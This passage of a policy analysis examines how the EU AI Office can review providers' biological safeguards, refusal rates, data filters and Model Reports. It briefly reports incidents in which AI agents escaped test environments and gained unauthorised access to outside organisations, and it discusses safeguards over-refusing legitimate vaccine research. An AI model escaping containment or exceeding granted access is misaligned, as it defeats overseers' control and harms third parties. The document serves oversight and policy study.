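Recital (f) encourages providers to spare beneficial biomedical capability, but no measure makes them report how much of it their safeguards cost. A provider can list its refused topics and describe its safeguards' limitations without mentioning blocked vaccine questions. Two other measures come close, but each leaves a way out:

- Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release and gives user feedback as an example of a method. Its purpose is to find out whether the systemic risk is still acceptable, and a frustrated virologist is no threat to public safety.
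- Appendix 3.3 requires providers to consider how far their safeguards "work as planned". This would cover excessive refusals only if the provider had planned to avoid them.

A provider that has measured its excessive refusals could even leave out the results, because Measure 7.3 covers only test results that are relevant to systemic risk. The Office could argue that the results are relevant because slower vaccine research makes a biological attack more damaging. But under recital (i), the whole chapter is to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which makes it difficult to turn a remark in the preamble into a duty.

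Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose that Larch's model receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are truly hazardous, and that its filter stops 99 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the ordinary ones. It stops 99 hazardous questions and 9,999 ordinary ones. Larch may well consider that acceptable if answering the 99 could have led to a catastrophe, but the Office cannot judge whether it is without knowing how many ordinary questions the filter stops. A test with equal numbers of hazardous and ordinary questions would make the same filter look almost perfect.

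SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and still answer harmless ones. Scores change from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that providers keep modifying their safeguards. The refusal rates in a Model Report may therefore be out of date within weeks, so a reviewer should look for the test date as well as the result.

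A benchmark also depends on guesses about what scientists ask. Real refusals would be better evidence. Larch could take a random sample of them, remove the users' identities, and have independent biologists judge how many of the questions were routine. The Code already mentions privacy-preserving logging as a way to monitor a model. The total number of refusals is less useful by itself, since it could fall either because Larch improved the filter or because virologists gave up and used something else.

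### How to review a training-data filter

Unlike a refusal, a filter on training data is meant to keep the model from having the dangerous knowledge at all. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls this "capability limitation". Developers of language models commonly use such methods.

A reviewer cannot tell whether the filter was good by asking the model questions. If Larch's model fails a question about a pathogen, the filter may have removed the relevant papers, or the papers may never have been in the data. The model may also be able to answer correctly but withhold the answer. If it fails a question about vaccines, the filter may have been too broad, or the model may be weak at the subject. A correct answer does not prove that the filter missed a document, because a capable model can sometimes infer an answer that was not in its training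 data.

The reviewer therefore needs evidence about the documents. The written rule and the number of documents Larch deleted from each field would be a start. It would be better to have biologists read a random sample of deleted and retained documents without knowing which are which. If Larch deleted 2 million documents and the biologists found 600 harmless ones in a sample of 1,000 deletions, Larch probably deleted about 1.2 million harmless documents.

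Hazardous documents that the filter missed are harder to find. If 1 in 100,000 retained documents is hazardous, almost 10,000 hazardous documents remain, but a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. The reviewer should therefore take most of the sample from documents that scored just below the threshold of 0.7, and search the rest for known hazards.

Larch could measure the filter's effect by training two smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, that are otherwise identical. Testing both on hazardous and beneficial biology would show what the filter had removed from each, though the effect might differ in a larger model. Larch could then retrain the filtered model on a modest amount of biology. If the dangerous ability returns after a day's work, the filter offers little protection against someone who can download and modify the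 model. A filtered model may also be able to use a search engine to look up what it never learned, so the reviewer should see results with search switched on.

The Code provides for some of this evidence. Testing teams, including independent external evaluators, should receive "relevant training data" where appropriate, and retraining is one of the attacks that safeguards must withstand. But the Code does not require a comparison model or a blind review of deleted documents, so Larch could submit a compliant description of its filter that gives a biologist almost no evidence for judging it.

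### Trusted access programmes

A provider can reduce the harm from a broad refusal rule by giving vetted scientists a less restricted version of the model, an arrangement known as a trusted access programme. Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe each version on the market, including differences in safeguards and systemic risks.

If Larch offers 300 laboratories a version without its output classifier, the 99 per cent success rate does not apply to those laboratories. Safety then depends on how well Larch checks applicants, whether laboratories share their passwords, and whether Larch notices unusual questions. The reviewer needs a separate assessment of this version, with its own tests.

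NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), written for specialised biological tools, suggests what to look for: levels of access matched to levels of risk, criteria for who counts as a legitimate user, and practices for verifying users. It also points out that managed access, unlike an open download, provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

The criteria for legitimate users, like a biological hazard criterion, can be too loose or too strict. A rule that requires only a university email address would admit a careless student and exclude a small vaccine company. A provider could also cite its programme to dismiss complaints about refusals, even if applicants wait months. The Office should therefore ask how many people applied, how many Larch turned down and how long decisions took.

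At present, the companies decide who gets access. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong hacking abilities, so they could fix weaknesses before others exploited them. SecureBio considers this a success, but an ad hoc one that depended on a single company's choice.

### GovAI's recommendations for the EU

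GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published on 19 October 2026, deals directly with what providers send to the Office. GovAI is also a subcontractor in the consortium that builds the Office's biological tests, so its proposals may carry some weight there. The study identifies three problems:

- Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that the Office cannot easily compare providers.
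- Tests have concentrated on the standard public version of a model. Other uses that could change the risk, such as trusted access programmes, have received less consistent attention.
- The Office has little view of how providers monitor new biological findings, pass them up the organisation and respond to them, before or after release.

The study makes nine recommendations and names five priority areas. GovAI notes that some of these recommendations depend on further action by the Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code. The table compares the five priorities with the Code's current wording, and the last column is inferred from that wording.

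| GovAI's priority | What the Code already requires | What a binding rule would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the biological risks of trusted access | A description of each version's safeguards and risks | Guidance that each version needs its own tests |
| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biology | General monitoring, and reports of serious incidents | Guidance on warning signs; a revised Code for new reporting deadlines |
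| Report how safeguards perform and withstand misuse | Tests under attack, with the results in the Report | Guidance on common measures |
| Link capability thresholds to named responses | A high-level description of safeguards for each tier | A revised Code |
| Report uplift in a standard format | Descriptions of tests, scoring and human comparisons | Guidance with a template |

Providers could adopt all five voluntarily. A template for reporting uplift studies would be the easiest for the Office to introduce, because the consortium's contract already includes a reporting template. The template could require the number of participants, the baseline, the success rates and the smallest effect the study could detect. Reviewers could then see at once that a result such as 5.2 against 6.6 per cent is largely inconclusive.

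Incident reporting would need more than a template. The Code's reporting deadlines start when a model is involved in actual harm, such as a death or a serious cybersecurity breach. If Larch discovered that a user had obtained dangerous instructions but not acted on them, this could be a near miss that calls for an updated Model Report, for which the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". That is too vague for biology, since the Office would want to know before anyone acted on the instructions.

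### Should there be a common standard?

GovAI's June report goes further on safeguards. It makes seven recommendations under four principles: comparability across companies, accounting for the deployment environment, treating safeguards as dynamic, and preserving legitimate scientific use. Under these recommendations, providers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often their safeguards block harmless questions. They would assess each major version of a model separately and strengthen safeguards as uplift grows, even within a single tier. They would also create trusted access programmes for vetted researchers and add other oversight wherever they relax a model's restrictions.

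The proposal to report wrongly blocked questions would fill the largest gap in the Code. It would also take a provider less work than any other recommendation in the two GovAI reports, since it needs only a set of harmless questions and a count of refusals.

STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides some groundwork for a standard. It is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results influenced decisions. STREAM is meant for public reports, but a reader at the Office could use it as a checklist for confidential ones. Without a standard, officials would have to improvise, as SecureBio says they did when Anthropic released its model Fable to the public amid fears that people could get round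 its safeguards.

However, a standard adopted now could fix an immature method in place. The Frontier Model Forum describes measuring safeguards' resilience to new attacks as an active area of research, and the JRC considers current safety benchmarks to be still in development. Providers would also tune their models to a shared benchmark, so if it omitted a category of hazard, every provider's safeguards could have the same gap. A common format can also make results look comparable when they are not. For example, two providers might both report 99 per cent when one tested a model on its own and the other tested an agent with a search engine.

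These objections apply much more to making every provider use the same test than to making every provider report the same information. The Office could require each provider to state its baseline, its sample size and its rate of wrongly blocked questions, and still let it choose its own test. The Office could also keep its own test private, as it already plans to do, and replace the questions from time to time.

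GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine several kinds of result to judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against a given type of attacker. Such a level would be convenient for an official without training in biology, but it could hide an important weakness. Larch might have an excellent classifier and poor vetting for its trusted access programme, while Alder has the reverse. Both could receive the same level, although someone with a stolen laboratory password would get much further with Larch.

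## How the Office can check what it was told

Larch wrote or commissioned nearly everything in its Model Report. If an official doubts the Report, the AI Office can demand more documents, test the model, require changes and impose a fine. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice" and reserves these formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

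### The formal powers and their conditions

The formal powers come from Article 91 (requests for information), Article 92 (evaluations), Article 93 (measures) and Article 101 (fines) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

A request for information needs the least justification. The Commission may demand the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any additional information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It does not have to suspect a breach. The Commission must state in the request its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to send and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

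The Office must consult the AI Board before evaluating a model. It can then evaluate the model only if the information it requested is insufficient to assess compliance or if it is investigating systemic risks at Union level, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In a systemic risk investigation, it does not have to request information first.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the machines that host it during an evaluation. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state during a conversation, and may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging, which keeps the Office's test questions private from the provider.

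If the Commission appoints outside experts to carry out the evaluation, they must be independent of providers. The Commission must consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to a particular expert in writing. No single contract automatically disqualifies an expert, so the Commission would have to consider Tern's earlier work for Larch but could still appoint Tern.

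Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" measures, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. Article 93 does not list Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission can therefore make a provider improve its biological safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".

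The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The only stated condition is that this must be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

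The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every ground. He estimates that 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion.

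Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What the 2026 amendments added

The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates to 8 July. It took effect on 27 July. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Office is now solely responsible for AI systems, such as chatbots, whose provider also developed the underlying model, except in areas such as policing and the courts.

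The Office's new powers over these systems let its officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, ask staff for explanations and seal rooms during an inspection, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*. Officials can also order a company to keep data and documents.

These powers would be very useful for checking a biological criterion, because staff could explain why they chose a pass mark and early drafts might show that it had changed. But the duty to assess biological risk falls on the model's provider, and Article 75a concerns AI systems. Larch could argue that the Office may not use an inspection of its chatbot to investigate how Larch trained the model to refuse questions. It is less clear whether that argument would cover Larch's output classifier, which runs as part of the chatbot. The power to enter premises is also of little use if the people who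 set the pass mark work in California.

The Commission's consolidated text marks no amendments to Articles 91 and 92. For the model itself, the Office still has to rely on what the provider sends and on its own tests.

### Asking Larch for its refusal guide

Suppose the Office notices that Alder's list of refused topics includes a hazardous category that Larch's list does not. Larch's reported success rate of 99 per cent does not show whether its model refuses questions in that category, because Larch's testers wrote their questions from the company's own refusal guide.

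When the Office asks for the guide, it must show that it needs it to assess compliance. This is fairly easy because the guide determines what Larch tested. The wording of the request is more likely to cause trouble. A two-page summary is a complete answer if the Office asks Larch to "describe" its refusal rules, but if it asks for the guide itself, in the version used for training, a summary is incomplete and exposes Larch to a fine.

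The guide omits the category, but the model may still have learned to refuse such questions from similar examples, so the Office decides to evaluate the model. Larch might object that the Office now has enough information to assess compliance, so the Office would do better to say that it is investigating a systemic risk.

Its experts ask the model 200 questions from the missing category. The model gives useful answers to 160 of them without safeguards and 150 with safeguards, so the safeguards stop only about 6 per cent of the answers they should.

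The Office can require a change only if it has a serious and substantiated concern that the answers could contribute to large-scale harm in the EU; a gap in the safeguards is not enough. Larch could reply that a textbook contains the same material, or cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which beginners with AI models did no better on the main measure than those without them. The Office would need biologists to explain why these answers remove a real obstacle for an attacker.

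Larch may prefer to settle. Under Article 93, it can use a structured dialogue to offer to add the category and repeat its tests, and the Commission can make that offer binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

A fine for poor risk assessment would be harder to justify, because Larch's figure of 99 per cent was accurate for the test it ran. The Commission would have to show that Larch knew about the gap or should have noticed it. An internal email warning that the guide and the test shared the same categories would be good evidence. Fining Larch for withholding the guide would be much easier, since the Commission would need only the request, the inadequate reply and proof that Larch had at least been careless.

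These powers are much less useful if the guide is too broad and blocks ordinary questions from vaccine researchers:

| Power | What the Office must show | If the guide omits a hazard | If the guide is too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Larch's test results depend on the guide | Weak case, because no measure clearly protects ordinary questions |
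| Evaluation | Insufficient information about compliance, or an investigation of systemic risk | The model may give dangerous answers | Probably no ground, unless the Office also suspects a hazard |
| Required safeguards | An evaluation has raised serious concern about systemic risk | Experts find the answers useful to an attacker | Almost impossible to show |
| Fine | An intentional or negligent infringement | Larch should have noticed the gap | No clear infringement |

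The Office can therefore force Larch to tighten a rule but has almost no way to make it relax one. The Office could raise the subject in a compliance dialogue, but Larch would be free to decline.

### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August.

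One set of requests, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content. The other, on safety and security, went to developers of the most advanced models. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests, but Borak cites a Commission spokesman as saying there were more than 30 recipients across both sets. The Commission has not published a list of recipients or said how many received the safety requests.

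According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Office used its safety requests to ask companies how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give external evaluators, how they follow up on the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Office also asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

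The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider. Mondaq explains that, for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so their providers must reply.

None of these accounts mentions a biological tier, pass mark or content rule. The Office may have obtained some biological information through its questions about external evaluators, since the Code requires evaluators to test for CBRN risks. The extra questions about Article 55 could cover more, but their wording is not public. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for digital policy, has said that the risks are currently mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a possible future danger (remarks published by cash.ch). Biology was therefore probably not a priority in August.

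### Replies, further questions and plans for testing

Two sets of hacking incidents in the summer prompted the later questions. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's summary of the article adds that the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

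In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen said that every company had answered the August requests and that the Office was still analysing the replies, eleven weeks after it had sent the questions (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). On 6 November, the Office had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices.

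She also said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked complete information. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. Asked about the next step, she said enforcement always starts with requests for information, but the Commission can also open investigations (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). No later step appears to have become public.

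The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment, a German trade publication relaying a report by Heise. It is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them but has not given details. Such an environment would suit the private biological tests that FAR.AI's consortium is writing, because the Office could run them without showing the questions to a provider.

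Fines may take much longer. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first proceedings within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether the Act covers testing

Lawyers dispute whether the Office may investigate the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to that activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the Office will not enforce the Act during testing but can intervene if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

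The official's argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a hacked company may have customers in the EU, while a model that gives dangerous answers in a closed test has no effect on any market. If Larch used such a model only internally, the Office might be unable to investigate.

The exemption matters much less once a model is on sale. Larch must then justify the release in its Model Report, and most of its evidence comes from tests run before release. Larch could hardly refuse to explain that evidence on the grounds that the tests took place during development.

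### When a biological failure becomes a reportable incident

Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the Act's duty to report serious incidents. They run from the day a signatory learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model;
- ten days for a death;
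- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

These deadlines suit hacking because the break-in is itself reportable. In a biological attack, months may pass between the model's answer and the harm. If Larch finds in October 2027 that a user has obtained dangerous answers, that counts as a near miss, and Larch has no fixed deadline for telling the Office. If someone dies in an attack in March 2028, Larch has ten days to report it after learning of the connection.

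Theft is an exception. If someone stole Larch's model, Larch would have to report the breach within five days, even if the thief had never asked the model about biology.

The Office could ask for earlier warnings, but it would have to define them narrowly. In the earlier example, one hazardous question got past Larch's filter for every million biology questions. At 50 million questions a month, reporting every failure would mean 50 reports a month, many of them probably about curious students. Better triggers would be a method that repeatedly bypasses the filter for different hazards, or a stranger's use of a vetted laboratory's account. Either would be a reason to act before anyone had made anything dangerous.

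Even a good definition works only if the provider notices the problem. If Larch monitors its users with a program based on its refusal guide, the program will miss the category that the guide omits. Larch could then honestly report no incidents while its model was answering questions in that category every day.

### Reports from inside a company

A member of Larch's staff might notice something the monitoring program misses. When enforcement began, the Office launched a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* lists engineers, contractors and compliance staff as examples. Whistleblowers can write in any EU language, remain anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The European Commission has promised to treat the information confidentially.

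Besides an anonymous inbox, the Office most needs to know which document to ask for. A former tester could tell it that the refusal guide exists, that an earlier draft had an extra category, or that Larch raised its pass mark from 70 to 80 after the model had scored 75. The Office could then request the earlier draft by name, and Larch would find it hard to call the request unnecessary.

A tip needs checking, because an employee may have misunderstood a decision or may resent the company. An anonymous employee can also be identified by the questions the Office asks. If only six people knew about the change in the pass mark, Larch would infer from a precise request that one of them had probably talked. The Office could protect its source by asking for every version of the pass mark, or by sending the same question to several providers.

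The tool is also for reporting possible violations of the Act, so an employee who thinks that Larch's filter blocks too much vaccine research may be right and still have no violation to report.

### Did confidential reporting fail?

One could read the autumn's events as a failure of confidential reporting. The Commission learned of some incidents from the press, found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, and in November was still asking how many incidents had occurred. The advisers on the Scientific Panel, whom Virkkunen met in October, were also concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

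The same events can also be seen as formal powers repairing the gaps. Before August 2026, providers did not have to answer the Office's requests or give it access to their models. Virkkunen had said that both would become mandatory that month, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The first known break-ins happened before then. The Office sent its requests about three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Every company replied, and the Office asked more questions where it was not satisfied.

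The more favourable view is plausible for hacking, but it is too early to say that the repair has worked. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows whether the replies were complete, and the Office has not announced an evaluation of any model.

The failure of reporting is more worrying for biology. A hacked company can find traces of the break-in and make them public, which gives the Office something to ask about, but a faulty refusal rule may leave no traces until someone uses the answers it let through. Without a tip or a test of its own, the Office would have no particular reason to ask Larch for its guide.

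The Office could still make routine requests. Before the powers took effect, Christoph suggested sending requests to all signatories instead of waiting for a specific failure, and the August questions on security came close to this. The Office could send a similar request on biology, asking every provider for its list of hazardous categories and the source of its test questions. The answers would show that Alder had a category Larch lacked, and that Larch had written its test from its own guide.

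## What outsiders can read and challenge

A virologist who suspects that Larch's refusal rule is badly drawn can read what Larch publishes, test the model, ask the Commission for documents and complain. In a few situations she can also go to court, but she has none of the Office's powers.

### What a signatory must publish

Under Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A Report's summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards. The Code sets no deadline for publishing it and does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory makes that judgement first. Larch could argue that nobody needs a summary because the Office already has the full Report. That reading is hard to reconcile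 with recital (e), in which signatories recognise the importance of engaging academia and civil society, because outsiders can't point out that a tier is too high if they have never seen it.

The signatory removes material from the summary to keep its safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. A list of terms that trigger a filter would be removed to protect the safeguard. Larch might withhold its pass mark as commercial information, arguing that its tests were expensive to build. Danger to the public is not a separate reason for removal. Larch could still leave out a hazardous test answer that had no commercial value and revealed nothing about a filter, because publishing it would hardly help to reduce systemic risk.

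Measure 10.2 does not assign anyone to check these removals. It also does not require the signatory to mark them or say which reason applies. The Office could compare the summary with the full Report and ask Larch to explain the differences, but the public would not know whether it had done so.

Suppose Larch's summary states only that it tested the model for biological risk and that its safeguards stopped 99 per cent of hazardous questions. A reader cannot tell that Larch removed a pass mark of 80, or a paragraph where an external evaluator called 80 too high. The evaluator might publish that opinion itself, since Measure 7.4 is meant to let evaluators control their own findings, but a confidentiality agreement with Larch could prevent it.

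### Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5

Some companies publish much more than this minimum, for example in system cards, which developers release with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. It explains that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and had not overcome several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

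Anyone who wants to judge that comparison also needs the card for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had published about three weeks earlier. For tests related to known weapons, that card gives the model's scores and the levels that Anthropic considers notable. On two long virology tasks, the level is 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the level is the experts' average of 0.221, and the model scored 0.58.

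The card also shows how much a score can depend on the way a company runs a test. Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and the order of two models reversed. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, so an outsider can conclude that a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between two models on this test proves very little.

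CB-2 concerns models that can replace scarce experts, and critics can use the published evidence to dispute Anthropic's assessment of it. Five biologists, each paired with an expert on language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered pathogen. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. A critic could cite the generalists' results as a warning sign. Anthropic can reply that the specialists kept a small advantage, that five teams is a very small sample, and that no expert in its other tests had rated a model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's.

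A reader still cannot tell what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The blogger thezvi makes this complaint about a later model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, although he agrees that the model had not reached CB-2. According to a passage he quotes, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. An outsider can see the increase but cannot tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have been enough to cross the threshold.

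The table compares some of the Model Report requirements in Measures 7.2 and 7.3 with the Opus 5.5 summary and the Mythos 5.1 card's account of its tests for known weapons.

| Required in a Model Report | What Anthropic made public | Verifiable, asserted or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed justification, with safety margins | The conclusion for Opus 5.5 and its main reasons | A reader can check the logic but has to trust the account of the model's weaknesses |
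| Conditions under which the justification would fail | The definition of CB-2, but no such conditions in the summary's biological paragraph | Absent there |
| Test results, methods and scoring | Scores, notable levels and rating scales for Mythos 5.1 | A reader can compare scores with levels; the scores themselves are asserted |
| At least five random samples from each evaluation | None for the known-weapons tests | Absent there |
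| Comparison of risk with safeguards and at full capability | Some scores from a version without safeguards, and a statement that safeguards make catastrophic risk low but "not negligible" | Asserted |
| Description of safeguards | Types of safeguard, such as classifiers and access controls | Anyone can test the refusals; the rule behind them is not in the card's biological summary |

Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 "rarely over-refused benign requests", but that result comes from its standard tests of general usage rules, wellbeing and bias. Those tests don't measure how often the expanded biological safeguards block a virologist's benign requests.

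Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names METR and Frontier Design as external testers. METR (2026) says it studied whether the model could speed up AI research and did not try to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Frontier Design is more relevant to biology because it ran the crop exercise for Mythos 5.1.

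### Testing the model from outside

The Code lets some researchers produce their own evidence. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable model after release. It must also give them access to the version with the fewest safeguards, though it may set stricter conditions for that version. The signatory publishes its criteria for judging applications. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules on matters such as user data and public safety.

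Evaluators may also publish what they find. If a team reports a fault to Larch on 1 November 2027, Larch can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, until 13 December. Larch can ask for a longer delay in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Evidence that Larch's filter misses a whole category of dangerous questions could well qualify, but evidence that it blocks ordinary vaccine research probably would not, so the team could publish that in December.

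The difficulty for outside evaluators is getting access, because the Code does not say how many evaluators are enough and Larch chooses among the applicants. Larch could reject a team that wants to count wrongly blocked questions, because the access is for monitoring systemic risk. That team could still ask the public version harmless questions, like any other customer, but without the Code's protection against retaliation.

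### Asking the Commission for a Model Report

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents that the Commission holds, including those it has received from companies. Applicants do not have to give a reason. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, and the applicant then has 15 to ask it to reconsider a refusal. The Commission has another 15 for its final decision and can extend each of its two deadlines by 15 more. These limits add up to about 15 weeks at most, but the procedure can take much longer, and in 2023 the European Ombudsman sent the European Parliament a special report about the Commission's delays.

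Three exceptions matter most for a Model Report. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If an exception covers only part of a document, the applicant should get the rest.

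The public security exception would probably justify withholding Larch's answer key. The pass mark of 80 is a harder case because disclosing it would hardly help an attacker. To keep it secret, Larch would have to rely on its commercial interests, and two judgments of the Court of Justice suggest different ways of handling that claim.

In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled in *Commission v Éditions Odile Jacob* (C-404/10 P) on a French publisher's request for documents from a Commission merger file. The publisher, Odile Jacob, had failed to buy businesses that the Lagardère group had to sell as a condition of the merger. The Court held that the Commission could presume, without examining each document, that release would harm both the companies' commercial interests and the purpose of its investigation. The presumption continued after the merger case had closed. An applicant could rebut it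 by showing that a particular document was not covered or that an overriding public interest justified release. Odile Jacob wanted the documents to support its own lawsuits, and the Court did not accept that as a public interest.

In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (C-175/18 P), decided in 2020, a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a report on a clinical trial. The agency had read the report and removed details such as batch numbers and a description of how the company measured the drug's concentration. The Court held that the agency was free to examine the report itself, and that the company had to explain specifically how releasing each disputed passage would harm it. The Court did not adopt the presumption of confidentiality that one of its advisers, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended for such reports.

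A Model Report looks more like PTC's document. It contains scientific evidence about a product's safety, and the company submits it because it wants to sell that product. A merger notification is also a routine filing made without any suspicion, but it belongs to a procedure with its own rules on who may see the file, whereas a Model Report belongs to no such procedure until the Office opens one.

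The analogy with medicines is limited because EU medicines law encourages the publication of trial results, whereas Article 78 of the AI Act stresses confidentiality. The Court also treated a presumption of secrecy as something the institution may choose to apply. PTC therefore shows that the Commission may examine a Model Report passage by passage, but does not clearly require it to.

If the Office began proceedings that could lead to a fine for Larch, the argument for following Odile Jacob would become much stronger, because the Commission's procedural rules restrict access to the file. Outsiders would then find it hardest to get the Report when the Office had serious doubts about it. Larch's replies to formal requests for information would probably also be harder to obtain than a Report it submitted routinely.

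An applicant who wants the pass mark should ask for it specifically, or for the Report without the test questions, answers and filter rules. Either request makes a blanket refusal harder to defend. She should also base her argument on public health, because her own difficulties with the model are a private interest.

If the Commission refuses, she can complain to the Ombudsman for free. The Ombudsman can inspect the withheld document and judge whether the Commission's reasons fit its contents, which no other outsider can do without going to court. The Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission. The Ombudsman has no authority over companies, so she cannot ask the Ombudsman to review the removals in Larch's own summary.

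### Who can complain about a model

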